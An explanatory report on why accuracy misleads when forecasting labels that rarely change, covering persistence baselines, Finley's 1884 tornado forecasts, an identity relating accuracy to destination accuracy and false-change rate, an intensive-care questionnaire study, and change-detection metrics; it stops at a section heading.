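# Forecasting categories that rarely change: why accuracy misleads, and which metrics expose a model that repeats the last label

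## How can a forecast that never predicts a change be right most of the time?

Many forecasts predict a category that someone records repeatedly, such as the severity grade on a patient's chart, the food-security phase of a district, or whether a solar flare occurs on a given day. Machine-learning researchers call the recorded category a label and a model that predicts it a classifier. In these series, the next label is very often the same as the last one. For example, a district in a food crisis this month will probably still be in one next month.

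A forecast can predict that the next label will equal the last without using a model. The *Glossary of Meteorology* lists this under its usual name, *persistence forecast*, and adds that forecasters often use it as a standard of comparison for other methods, especially over very short ranges. It is also called copying, the last-label baseline or, in research on data streams, the no-change classifier. When labels rarely change, a persistence forecast is right nearly every time, but by construction it misses every change, and predicting those changes is usually the purpose of forecasting.

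A model can reach 95% accuracy just by repeating the last label, and a reader can't tell this from the accuracy alone. A similar problem arose in 1884 with tornado forecasts, and it is still the standard teaching example.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Between March and May 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, generally twice a day. For each district and period he declared conditions favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

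| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

This kind of table, which compares forecasts with outcomes, is called a confusion matrix. Its four cells count the hits (28), false alarms (72), misses (23) and correct negatives (2,680). A label with more than two possible values needs more rows and columns, with the correct forecasts along the diagonal.

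The table gives four measures. Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that were correct, (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Precision is the share of tornado forecasts that came true, 28 out of 100. Recall is the share of actual tornado occasions that Finley forecast, 28 out of 51, or 55%. The base rate is how often the event happens, 51 times in 2,803, or 1.8%.

Finley published the accuracy. Within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions, without looking at a weather map, would have been right 2,752 times. That is 98.2%, which is better than Finley. A letter to *Science* signed "G" had already made the same complaint a month after Finley's article, and Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, quotes it: "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. (Beh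 suspects that G was Gilbert, but knows of nothing in the literature to confirm it.)

Finley's tornado warnings lowered his accuracy for a reason that also applies to labels that rarely change. A forecaster who never warned would have made 2,752 correct forecasts. Finley in effect switched 100 of that forecaster's forecasts to "tornado". The switch turned an error into a hit in 28 cases and a correct forecast into a false alarm in the other 72, a net loss of 44 that left Finley with 2,708 correct. With only two possible outcomes, warnings raise accuracy only if more than half of them come true, and warnings of a rare event seldom do that well. Finley's did in his eight-hour forecasts for May, when eight of his ten tornado forecasts came true. On the counts that Murphy tabulates, his accuracy for that batch was 98.6%, against 97.5% for never warning.

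When Finley warned of a tornado, one followed 28% of the time, about fifteen times the base rate, so few people would conclude from the pooled figures that never warning was the better service. *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful* (Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno, 2014) describes this general problem as the accuracy paradox, in which a model with lower accuracy may have greater predictive power than one with higher accuracy. The textbook explanation is class imbalance, meaning that some labels are much rarer than others. If one label covers 98% of the cases, a forecaster who always predicts it is right 98% of the time.

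Gilbert proposed leaving out the correct negatives and dividing the hits by the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast or observed, which gives 28 / (28 + 72 + 23), or 0.228. He then noticed that some hits would come by luck. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions could expect 100 × 51 / 2,803 hits, or a little under two. He subtracted these lucky hits from the top and bottom of the fraction and got 0.216.

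The logician C. S. Peirce instead imagined that an infallible witness makes some fraction of the forecasts and a witness who knows nothing about the weather makes the rest. He then calculated what fraction the infallible witness must supply to produce the observed results. The ignorant witness says "tornado" equally often whether or not one is coming. That witness's contribution therefore cancels when we take the share of tornado occasions with a warning and subtract the share of quiet occasions with a warning, which leaves the infallible witness's fraction. For Finley, this is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523.

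Peirce's figure is more than twice Gilbert's for the same forecasts. The 72 false alarms are few compared with the 2,752 quiet occasions but many compared with the 28 hits, so choosing between the two measures partly means deciding how much false alarms matter. A forecaster who never warns scores zero on both of Gilbert's ratios and on Peirce's. According to Murphy, later researchers rediscovered these measures more than once, and meteorologists still use them, mostly under newer names such as the critical success index and the true skill statistic.

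### Naming the commonest label and repeating the last one

A constant forecast, such as "no tornado" every day, always gives the most common label, regardless of what just happened. Persistence repeats the last label instead. The two are easy to confuse because both forecast a quiet day after a quiet day. They differ only after the rarer label has appeared. The day after a tornado, persistence forecasts another tornado, while the constant rule still forecasts none.

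This gives a simple test of which rule will score higher. *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013) derives it for labels with two values. The rules disagree only when the last label was the rarer one, so persistence scores higher if the rarer label follows itself more than half the time. With more than two classes, persistence scores higher if, after a rarer label, a repeat is more likely than a move to the most common label. The paper instead puts the threshold at one over the number of classes, which does not hold in general.

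The accuracy of each rule depends on one quantity, and it is a different quantity for each. The constant rule scores the share of the commonest label. For persistence, call a forecast occasion a *changed case* if the true label differs from the last one and a *stable case* if it equals it, and let the *change rate* r be the share of all cases that are changed. Persistence is right on every stable case and wrong on every changed case. Its accuracy is therefore exactly

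1 − r.

The accuracy of copying the last label depends only on how often the label changes. The number of categories, how common each one is, and how hard the changes are to foresee don't affect it. If 5% of cases change, copying is right 95% of the time. In the intensive-care records studied in *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (Fracarolli and Riezler, 2026), 3.81% of the scored answers change from one day to the next, so copying scores 96.19%.

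Bifet and colleagues report both accuracies on four data sets for testing classifiers of streaming data. The last column follows from the one before it.

| Data set | What the label records | Always naming the commonest label | Copying the last label | Change rate r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | whether a flight is delayed | 55% | 58% | 42% |
| Electricity | whether the price is up or down | 58% | 85% | 15% |
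| KDD99 | type of network traffic or attack | 60% | 99% | 1% |
| Ozone | whether it is a high-ozone day | 97% | 94% | 6% |

The best-known case is the Electricity dataset, which covers about two years of half-hourly prices in New South Wales. The label is "up" if the price is above its moving average over the previous 24 hours and "down" if it is below. A price above its daily average tends to stay there, so the labels come in long runs. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, calculated how often copying the previous label would be right if there were no runs. With 58% of labels "down" and 42% "up", two labels drawn independently match with probability 0.58² + 0.42², or 51%. Copying is actually right 85% of the time, and the difference of 34 points comes entirely from the order of the labels.

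Researchers had been using this data set to test whether classifiers can notice that conditions have changed and adapt. Žliobaitė showed that a good score is little evidence that they can. Her example is a classifier that ignores every input and looks only at past labels. Its change detector goes off at random, and each time it does, the classifier starts learning again from the most recent data. Accuracy rises with the number of false alarms, from 58% when the detector never goes off and the classifier always predicts the most common label, to 85% when it goes off at every step and the classifier repeats the last label.

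Bifet and colleagues collected the published accuracies of 16 stream classifiers on the Electricity dataset and found that only six beat repeating the last label, one of which was tested on only a subset of the data. Many of the others looked respectable against the wrong baseline, the 58% accuracy of always predicting the most common label.

The omission persists, including in research on world models, which learn to predict what an agent will observe next, often as images. Researchers score these models by how closely their predictions match the future, but rarely report what copying the latest observation would have scored. *Persistence Floors* (Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman, 2026) reports that copying alone cleared a threshold of 0.5 in 28 of 38 combinations of model, environment and way of reading out the prediction.

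### Rare classes and rare changes

A series has class imbalance when some labels are much rarer than others, and *change imbalance* when changes are much rarer than repeats. Shuffling the series can alter its change imbalance, which depends on the order of the labels, but not its class imbalance, which depends only on how often each label occurs.

A popular data set of poker hands shows the difference. The label is the kind of hand, and the classes are very unequal, since a full house is far rarer than a pair. In the original file the hands are in no particular order, and copying the last label is right 43% of the time, so changes outnumber repeats. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that a second version, distributed with a widely used software package, has the hands in a different order, for reasons that remained unclear. On that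 version copying is right about 75% of the time. Both files have the same class imbalance, but reordering the rows cut the change rate from 57% to about 25%.

KDD99, by contrast, has no unusual class imbalance, with its three largest classes making up 60%, 18% and 17% of the data. But network attacks come in long bursts, so only about one label in a hundred differs from the one before.

The two imbalances are partly linked, though. Every change has a label other than the most common one on at least one side, and each occurrence of a rarer label can be part of at most two changes, one before it and one after. The change rate therefore cannot be much more than twice the combined share of the rarer labels. In the Ozone data, high-ozone days are 3% of the total, so r can be at most about 6%. It reaches 6% because most high-ozone days stand alone. Extreme class imbalance always makes changes rare,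 but changes can also be rare when the classes are equally common, so class counts alone will not reveal rare changes.

### An invented example

From here on, this report uses a made-up data set of 1,000 forecast occasions on an ordered scale with four levels, such as alert stages or grades of severity. A *transition table* gives the count or probability of each next label given each last label. In the table for this data set, the rows show the last observed level and the columns show the level that came next.

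| Last level | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 400 |
| 2 | 6 | 283 | 10 | 1 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 186 | 7 | 200 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 93 | 100 |
| Total | 395 | 301 | 203 | 101 | 1,000 |

The stable cases lie on the diagonal and total 388 + 283 + 186 + 93 = 950. The other 50 cases are changes, with 30 above the diagonal, where the level went up, and 20 below it, where the level went down. So r is 5.0% and persistence scores 95.0%. Always predicting level 1, the most common level, scores only 39.5%. If the next level were independent of the last one and the totals stayed the same, persistence would score about 30%.

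Copying the last label can score this high on real data. It is 95.07% accurate on Forest Covertype, a data set of 581,012 small plots of American forest with seven types of tree cover, probably because neighbouring plots sit next to each other in the file. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* compares this with the 88.04% scored by a simple trained classifier that had a change detector and access to the data's 54 descriptive attributes.

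In the invented data, repeats outnumber changes by 19 to 1, but the classes are only mildly imbalanced. Level 1 is about four times as common as level 4, which still appears 101 times. An analyst who checked for rare classes, as most textbooks advise, would therefore find little to worry about.

Persistence can be compared with Finley's tornado forecasts by treating "change" as the event to forecast instead of "tornado". It then has no hits, no false alarms, 50 misses and 950 correct negatives. Its recall of changes is zero, and its precision is undefined because it never forecasts a change. Although persistence often predicts each of the four levels, for changes it is equivalent to Gilbert's forecaster who says "no tornado" all season.

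## How much of an accuracy figure comes from copying?

A model's forecast differs from a persistence forecast only when the model predicts something other than the last label. The model's accuracy is therefore exactly the accuracy of copying the last label plus the net gain or loss from those differing predictions.

Suppose a model trained on the invented data, which has 50 changes in 1,000 occasions, predicts a level other than the last one 40 times. On 15 of these occasions, the level changes and the model predicts the right new level. On 5, the level changes but the model predicts the wrong new level. On the other 20, the level stays the same.

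| The level | The model forecast | Copying is | The model is | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stayed the same | the last level | right | right | 930 |
| stayed the same | another level | right | wrong | 20 |
| changed | the last level | wrong | wrong | 30 |
| changed | the correct new level | wrong | right | 15 |
| changed | a wrong new level | wrong | wrong | 5 |

The model is right 930 + 15 = 945 times, an accuracy of 94.5%. Copying the last level is right 950 times, an accuracy of 95.0%. Of the model's 945 correct forecasts, 930 repeat the last level, so copying would also have gotten more than 98% of them right.

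Copying and the model score differently only on the 15 changes the model named correctly and the 20 false changes it predicted, which leaves the model five correct forecasts behind. A model beats copying only if its correctly named changes outnumber its false changes. When a change does happen, naming the wrong new level doesn't affect the comparison, because copying is wrong on those cases too.

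The same rule can be written with rates. *Destination accuracy* is the share of changed cases on which the model named the correct new label, here 15 out of 50, or 30%. The *false-change rate* is the share of stable cases on which it predicted a change, here 20 out of 950, or 2.1%. Changed cases make up a share r of the total and stable cases a share 1 − r, which gives the identity that Fracarolli and Riezler use in their intensive-care study:

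accuracy − persistence accuracy = r × destination accuracy − (1 − r) × false-change rate.

For the invented model the right-hand side is 0.05 × 0.30 − 0.95 × 0.021, or 0.015 − 0.020, which is the half-point loss.

Copying is hard to beat when changes are rare, because the false-change rate applies to far more cases than destination accuracy does. With r at 5%, there are 19 stable cases for every changed one, so a one-point rise in the false-change rate lowers overall accuracy 19 times as much as a one-point rise in destination accuracy raises it. A model that names 30% of the changes correctly falls behind copying once its false-change rate exceeds 1.6%. If only 1% of cases changed, the limit would be 0.3%.

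With only two labels, a departure on a changed case always lands on the right label, so more than half of the departures must be right for a model to beat copying, as with Finley's tornado warnings. With more labels, a smaller share can be enough. A model with 15 correctly named changes, 15 wrongly named ones and 10 false changes would beat copying even though only 15 of its 40 departures were right.

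A model can score below copying and still predict some changes. Of the invented model's 40 departures, 20 fell on real changes, whereas 40 random departures would have hit about two, since only one case in twenty is a change. But a model that departed just five times, each time on a case that didn't change, would also score 94.5%. So would one that named 45 of the 50 changes correctly and made 50 false changes. Accuracy and r together determine only the difference between the number of correctly named changes and the number of false changes. A reader who also knows the destination accuracy can work out the false-change rate, even if it is unpublished.

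### Maps on which little changes

Land-use modellers have long kept these counts separately. Pontius, Castella and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons and challenges in land change modeling*, recommend reporting hits, wrong hits, misses and false alarms, where a wrong hit is a real change that the model assigned to the wrong category. They compared 13 applications of land-change models from nine countries. Only seven were more accurate, at the resolution of the original maps, than a "null model" that predicts no change (persistence). In seven of the 13, not necessarily the same seven, the modellers had taken the final amount of each land category from the map they were trying to predict. The highest accuracy, 97% for Santa Barbara, came from a landscape that hardly changed and a model that predicted less than half of the change that did occur.

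In a second example, a model with 97% accuracy did worse than copying would have done. In *Intensity Analysis and the Figure of Merit's Components*, Varga, Pontius and colleagues started from a 2006 land-use map of a 25 km by 25 km square in north-east Hungary and simulated land use in 2012. Land changed category on 1.12% of the area. The simulation put changes on 1.53% of the area but predicted the right change in the right place on only 0.02%. Their error figures imply that false changes covered 1.47%. By the identity, the simulation's accuracy was therefore 1.45 points lower than that of copying the 2006 map, at 97.4% against 98.9%. They ran the simulation to demonstrate ways of assessing such models, and they call its percentage of correct cells misleading.

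The gap can be much wider. *TerraNostra-Bench* (Mozaffari, Castaño and colleagues, 2026) tests models that produce global land-use maps at one-kilometre resolution. Copying last year's map is right on 99.47% of pixels but, by construction, wrong on every pixel that changed. Four neural networks are right on 79% to 85% of all pixels and on 35% to 39% of the changed ones. For the network that scores best on changed pixels, the identity implies about 90 false changes for every correct one.

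That comparison puts the networks at a disadvantage, because copying last year's map requires the true map for that year. Two of the four networks started from the true map of 2000 and then predicted each year up to 2014 from their own previous output, while the other two were given no earlier map. Most of their "false changes" are therefore errors in mapping the land rather than predictions that it would change. Still, repeating the 2000 map unchanged for the whole period gets 97.04% of pixels right, and it uses no more observed maps than the first two networks did.

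Models that predict quantities can also score well and still do worse than copying. Surazhsky and colleagues' navigation model accounted for 97.94% of the variance in what it was predicting, but copying the previous observation accounted for 99.62%. The model's squared error was 5.4 times that of copying.

### Forecasting a physician's answers

The intensive-care study is the most thorough test of the identity on a label that rarely changes. Its data come from a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany, where senior physicians answer a questionnaire about every patient at 2 pm each day.

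Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, explain why the hospital collects these answers. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and no routine record states exactly when it starts. Earlier researchers had calculated sepsis labels from measurements such as heart rate and temperature, then used the same measurements as inputs to their models. Such a model can score well by relearning the formula used to calculate the label. A physician's judgement provides a label that doesn't come from a formula.

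These judgements are fairly stable from day to day. *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues, 2022) describes the survey. In its first year, the working diagnosis had five grades, from no sign of sepsis to septic shock, and it stayed the same in 82.7% of 5,809 day-to-day transitions.

Fracarolli and Riezler used about six years of questionnaires to forecast the next day's answers to 45 items. Four items are overall judgements, nine are possible sites of infection, and 32 concern the state of the patient's organs. The data contain 29,715 pairs of consecutive days. They kept each patient's records in only one of the training, validation and test sets, because an earlier split by hospital stay had left 24 patients in both training and test.

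The test set covers 539 patients and 281,952 cells, where a cell is one item on one pair of days. The answer changed in 10,754 cells, so r is 3.81%. The rate varies widely between items, from 0.1% for the chronic gastrointestinal dysfunction field to 30% for the judgement of whether a patient improved, worsened or stayed the same over the last 24 hours.

They compared copying with two other forecasts that use only the questionnaire. The first is a one-line rule that copies every answer except "new", which it changes to "acute". Physicians record an organ problem as "new" if it began in the last 24 hours and "acute" if it has lasted longer, so a problem that is new today should not be new tomorrow. The second is a transition matrix, which looks up the most frequent next answer in the training data for each item and last answer.

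The neural networks also received 24 hours of readings on 107 clinical variables. The ungated network forecasts each answer directly. The gated model mixes the network's scores for the possible answers with scores from the one-line rule, in proportions it learns. The researchers trained the change-weighted model with changed cells counting five times as much as unchanged ones. The last column of the table gives macro-F1, an average that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.

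| Forecast | Accuracy | Destination accuracy | False-change rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 96.19% | 0% | 0% | 0.8705 |
| One-line rule | 96.32% | 3.49% | 0% | 0.8711 |
| Transition matrix | 96.34% | 7.23% | 0.13% | 0.8681 |
| Ungated network | 93.39% | 20.74% | 3.73% | 0.8033 |
| Gated model | 96.09% | 4.43% | 0.27% | 0.8730 |
| Change-weighted model | 92.93% | 12.53% | 3.88% | 0.8425 |

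The ungated network is a good check on the identity because it predicts the new label correctly for the most changed cells. Its gain is 0.0381 × 0.2074, or 0.0079, and its loss is 0.9619 × 0.0373, or 0.0359. The difference is −0.0280, which takes 96.19% down to the reported 93.39%. The network predicted the new label correctly in about 2,230 changed cells and predicted false changes in about 10,100 stable ones. Because there are 25 stable cells for every changed one, its false-change rate of 3.73% would have had to be about 0.8% to match the accuracy of copying.

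The one-line rule finds far fewer changes, about 375, but makes no false ones. It makes none only because the researchers corrected some of the data. In 27 cells of the full data set, eight of them in the test set, physicians had entered "new" two days in a row. The researchers treated these as recording errors and changed the second entry to "acute", with the agreement of the physicians who fill in the form. Without that correction, the rule makes eight false changes, too few to alter its rounded accuracy.

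The transition matrix has the highest accuracy in the table, although it uses no clinical readings. It correctly predicts about twice as many changes as the rule, but false predictions of change cancel most of the gain. Its lead over the rule is so small that 539 patients are too few to confirm it.

The gated model has the best macro-F1, beating the rule by 0.0019 (95% interval 0.0006 to 0.0031), but its accuracy is 0.22 points lower. The eight fields that record whether an organ problem is new or acute account for all of the macro-F1 gain, and the other 37 items together pull the average down slightly. The model would reproduce the rule exactly if its gate stayed shut, so its design did not force it to lose accuracy. The researchers chose among versions of the model by macro-F1, and the version they chose departs from the rule more often than is best for accuracy. A similar model with a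 gate over plain copying did worse than the rule on all four measures.

### A forecaster that learned to copy

Fracarolli and Riezler also tested general forecasting models that other teams had trained on large collections of time series: two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, its successor Chronos-2, and a medical forecaster called MIRA. Each received up to seven days of a patient's earlier answers. Without further training, the models scored between 95.0% and 96.0%, all below the score from copying the last answer, and their predictions matched that answer in 98.4% to 99.7% of cells.

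The researchers then trained the small Chronos-Bolt on the questionnaire itself, using 835,133 series of answers. The resulting model repeated the previous answer on all but two of the 281,952 test cells. Training raised its accuracy from 95.99% to 96.19%, so anyone who saw only the accuracy would think the training had worked, but its destination accuracy was zero to four decimal places.

Part of the explanation is how the researchers turned forecasts into answers. These models forecast numbers with a range of uncertainty. The researchers took the median and rounded it to the nearest permitted answer. For a yes-or-no item last answered "no", the median stays at "no" until the forecast probability of "yes" reaches a half. A model could have learned that one patient's answer has a 30% chance of changing and another's a 1% chance, and both forecasts would still repeat the last answer.

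To see how much the rounding mattered, they replaced it with a fitted step that converts nine points of the forecast distribution into a probability for each answer. They tested this on the larger Chronos-Bolt without retraining the forecaster. Destination accuracy rose from 1.18% to 9.51%, while overall accuracy fell from 96.01% to 95.94%. The identity gives roughly 1,020 correctly named changes and 1,730 false ones.

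To test whether the eightfold rise came from information in the forecasts that rounding had hidden, the researchers fitted the same step again using only the patient's last answer. This version is in effect the transition matrix and scored the same, naming 7.23% of changes correctly with 96.34% accuracy. Adding the forecasts to the last answer raised macro-F1 by 0.0006 and lowered destination accuracy by 0.36 points. The forecasts therefore added little to what a lookup table already provided.

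A better forecast than copying was available, although the fine-tuned model copied the last answer in all but two cells. The one-line rule improves on copying in about 375 cells, so the fine-tuned model must have missed nearly all of those improvements. Further training on the same data also moved MIRA closer to copying, and it departed from the last answer on 0.7% of cells, down from 1.6%. More of those departures were right, and it predicted 6.95% of changes correctly, up from 4.33%, but it still predicted enough false changes to keep its accuracy at 96.07%.

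### Which hours and which cells to count

The gated model's small advantage in macro-F1 depends on two choices, one of which is when the clinical readings stop. Each questionnaire covers the 24 hours up to 2 pm. In the main setting, the readings end six hours before that, so 18 of their 24 hours fall inside the period the physician is about to assess, and the model is partly describing that period instead of forecasting it. The researchers also retrained the model with readings that end when the previous questionnaire's period ends, which is closer to a true next-day forecast.

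The other choice is which cells to score. A physician who answers that no organ is failing never sees the questionnaire's detailed questions about each organ. The researchers filled in those answers as "no", and filled-in answers of this kind make up 68.5% of the scored cells. Leaving them out raises r from 3.81% to 5.96% and lowers the accuracy of copying from 96.19% to 94.04%, even though the forecasts stay the same. That two-point drop is about ten times the accuracy gap between the gated model and the rule.

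The table shows the gated model's score minus the rule's under each combination.

| Readings end | Cells scored | Accuracy | Destination accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours before the new form's 2 pm | all | −0.22 points | +0.94 points | +0.0019 |
| At the previous form's 2 pm | all | −0.14 points | +0.16 points | +0.0001 |
| Six hours before the new form's 2 pm | entered by a physician | −0.05 points | +1.09 points | 0.0000 |
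| At the previous form's 2 pm | entered by a physician | −0.01 points | +0.04 points | −0.00005 |

Every difference in accuracy and destination accuracy here is statistically distinguishable from zero, but for macro-F1 only the gain in the top row and the tiny loss in the bottom row are. In all four settings the gated model predicts more changes correctly than the rule, but it also predicts enough false changes to make its accuracy lower than the rule's. Whether macro-F1 improves depends on the setting. Moving the end of the readings matters most for the claim that the model predicts changes before they happen, because it removes about five-sixths of the gain in destination accuracy when all cells are scored.

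It is less clear which cells to score. Leaving out the filled-in answers removes many easy cases, but it also removes 51% of the changes, including 1,207 in which a filled-in "no" became a recorded "yes". A doctor would presumably want to know about those. Fracarolli and Riezler would score all cells and also report results for the smaller set, because they argue that a filled-in "no" is still something the physician asserted. They compare the two sets only on accuracy. Many answers never occur in the smaller set, so copying's macro-F1 there is either 0.53 or 0.94, depending on how the scorer treats the absent answers.

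### Ranking the questions or the patients

A forecast that is poor at deciding when to predict a change from the last answer might still rank cells well by how likely they are to change, which would help a nurse or doctor decide what to check. To test this, the researchers scored each cell by how often, in the training data, the same item changed from the same last answer. They measured the ranking by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen changed cell scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

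The area under the curve was 0.83 across all cells, but most of that ranking came from telling items apart. A score based only on the item, with no information about the patient, reached 0.79. When the researchers compared cells only within the same item and averaged the results, the area fell to 0.65.

Suppose one item changes on 30% of days and another on 0.5%, with 1,000 cells each, and every cell's score is its item's change rate. Nearly all the changed cells belong to the first item and most of the stable ones to the second, so the pooled area under the ROC curve is 0.79. Within each item, every cell has the same score, so the area is exactly 0.5. The pooled figure is higher only because some items change more often than others, which the staff already know.

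The remaining 0.65 reflects differences between last answers to the same item. The score doesn't separate patients with the same last answer, because it is identical for all of them. The pattern was the same for the cells that physicians had entered themselves, where the area was 0.92 across all items and 0.75 within items.

### Why the answers repeat

The tablet displays the physician's own previous entries. Lindner and colleagues add that senior physicians were on call for a week at a time, so the same person often assessed a patient on successive days. Some repeated entries may therefore be yesterday's answers left in place, while others may reflect a condition that hasn't changed. Fracarolli and Riezler cannot separate the two in their data. They forecast the recorded assessment, so a model that copies the last label may score well partly because physicians copy their own earlier entries.

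In an earlier check of 126 patients, Lindner and colleagues had a second physician fill in a short printed version of the form. Agreement on the working diagnosis was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but agreement on whether an infection was suspected was slight. The agreement on diagnosis is some evidence that the recorded diagnoses reflect the patient's condition. It is weaker evidence about the repeated diagnoses, because two colleagues who know a patient can agree on today's diagnosis and both be slow to revise yesterday's.

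A patient whom the physician marks as "worsened" on two successive days counts as a stable case, so even an accurate record of changes would not reliably show which patients are getting worse.

The study covers a single unit, and its records don't show when physicians completed each form, so the researchers cannot establish how early a real forecast could have been made. They had also tuned the model's settings on the older split, in which some patients appeared in both the training and test sets. The hospital revised the questionnaire in 2017, so one item, suspicion of infection, can't be compared across the two versions, but dropping it barely changes the main result.

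The high score for copying does not seem to depend on a quiet period. The researchers trained models on patients from before the Covid-19 pandemic and tested them on patients treated during it. The test patients were considerably sicker, but 3.89% of cells changed, almost the same rate as before. The gated model again scored slightly higher than the rule on macro-F1 and lower on accuracy. The researchers conclude only that the models they tried show no consistent advantage over simple forecasts in this hospital's records, not that changes in these answers are unpredictable.

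## Which measures show whether a model foresees changes?

Accuracy reveals only the difference between a model's correctly named changes and its false ones. To find out how many changes a model foresaw, an analyst has to count the outcomes separately. For the invented model, which scores half a point below copying, the counts are:

- H = 15 changes where the model named the correct new level
- W = 5 changes where it predicted a change but named the wrong level
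- M = 30 changes it missed
- F = 20 false changes, predicted on stable cases
- S = 930 stable cases it left alone

*FinLifeBench* (2026) tests whether language models can reconstruct a customer's finances from long banking conversations. It uses a similar split into correct, wrong-value, missed and spurious changes. Most recorded states stay the same from one checkpoint to the next, so accuracy at a checkpoint can hide whether a model applied the updates correctly.

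Six measures follow from the counts.

| Measure | Formula | Invented model | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-capture rate | (H + W) / (H + W + M) | 20/50 = 40% | 0% |
| Change precision | (H + W) / (H + W + F) | 20/40 = 50% | undefined |
| F1 of change | 2(H + W) / (2(H + W) + M + F) | 40/90 = 0.44 | 0 |
| Critical success index | (H + W) / (H + W + M + F) | 20/70 = 0.29 | 0 |
| Destination accuracy | H / (H + W + M) | 15/50 = 30% | 0% |
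| False-change rate | F / (F + S) | 20/950 = 2.1% | 0% |

The *change-capture rate* is the recall of change, meaning the share of actual changes for which the model predicted a change. It does not count false changes, so a model that predicts a change every time scores 100%. *Change precision* is the share of predicted changes for which a change of any kind occurred, and it does not count the changes the model missed. On the corrected intensive-care data, the one-line rule that turns "new" into "acute" has a change precision of 100% but predicts only 3.49% of the changes correctly.

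F1 is the harmonic mean of the capture rate and change precision. The critical success index (CSI) is Gilbert's first ratio for Finley's tornado forecasts, with "change" in place of "tornado". Since F1 = 2 × CSI / (1 + CSI), the two always rank models in the same order, so reporting both adds little. Both leave out S, the stable cases that dominate ordinary accuracy. Both also treat a missed change and a falsely predicted one as equally bad, though one may do more harm than the other.

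None of these four measures depends on which new label the model predicted. Destination accuracy does, but it combines missed changes and wrong new labels in one score. It equals the capture rate multiplied by the share of captured changes for which the model predicted the correct new label, here 40% × 75% = 30%. A model that captured every change but predicted the correct new label for only 30% of them would have the same score. With only two labels, destination accuracy equals the capture rate.

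An average over many series can also hide which changes a model gets right. Fracarolli and Riezler's gated model correctly predicted 4.43% of all changes. It correctly predicted 28% and 25% of changes in the fields recording whether a lung or kidney problem is new or acute, but only 0.1% of changes in the working diagnosis, which changed on 12% of days.

The false-change rate ignores the changed cases altogether, and it usually looks small because its denominator is so large. A rate of 2.1% sounds harmless, but half of the invented model's predicted changes are false. The change rate r connects the two figures:

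change precision = r × capture rate / (r × capture rate + (1 − r) × false-change rate).

The invented model's precision is 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.020), or 50%. If it kept the same capture rate and false-change rate on a series where only 1% of cases change, its precision would fall to 16%. Precision, F1 and the critical success index are therefore hard to compare between data sets with different change rates.

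Precision is undefined for a forecast that never predicts a change, such as persistence, and authors handle this differently. *FinLifeBench*, for example, sets precision to zero when a model returns an empty list of events. Calculating F1 directly from the counts, as in the table, avoids the problem.

### The same name for different formulas

Authors use these names inconsistently, so a report has to state its formulas. For example, *From Coverage to Causes* (2025), a study of automated bug-finding in JavaScript engines, defines "false alarm rate" as false positives divided by all actual negatives, which gives 2.1% for the invented model. Weather forecasters also use a false alarm *ratio*, which divides false positives by the number of alarms and gives 50%.

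*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) forecasts when a car on a motorway will change lanes and uses a third denominator, recordings in which the car keeps its lane. Each of these recordings counts as one false alarm if the predicted probability of a lane change ever crosses the alarm threshold, so longer recordings give a model more chances to fail. If the invented model's false changes were independent, a run of 30 stable occasions would have a 47% chance of containing at least one. The same model's false alarm rate could therefore be reported as 2.1%, 50% or 47%.

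"Accuracy on changed cases" is ambiguous too, since it could mean the capture rate or destination accuracy. Fracarolli and Riezler say theirs is "destination accuracy on changed cells, not change detection". They give the same warning about their macro-F1 on changed cells, which averages F1 over the possible answers and is not the F1 of change in the table above.

These measures depend on how "changed" is defined. *Grid-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the final state of a grid, and separates errors on cells that should change from errors on cells that should end as they began. A cell that changes and later returns to its first value belongs to the second group. Likewise, when a daily label is forecast a week ahead, a two-day rise that ends before the week does is not counted as a change.

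### Whether, where to and when

A forecast of change can specify whether the label will change, what it will change to, and when. Destination accuracy measures whether the predicted new label is right, and the other five measures cover only whether a change occurs. All six require the change to occur on exactly the predicted occasion. If a model predicts a change for Tuesday and it happens on Wednesday, the model is charged with a false change on Tuesday and, unless it also predicted a change for Wednesday, a miss on Wednesday. A model that predicted no change on either day would have only the miss.

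To give credit for near misses, analysts accept a predicted change if a real one occurs within a set number of steps, called a *tolerance window*. *CADENCE* (2026) forecasts a business's recurring payments and scores timing as the share of predicted dates that fall within one day, or within three days, of the actual payment. This score covers only cases where the model made a prediction and a payment followed within 200 days, so it ignores payments the model failed to predict. A method that predicts only the most regular payments can therefore score well.

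*CADENCE* reports separately how many predictions a payment followed and how many payments had a prediction. To compare its model with an older system, it sets the new model's threshold so that both flag recurring payments with equal precision. Any gain in recall then comes without a higher share of false alarms.

### Predicting when a robot will switch tasks

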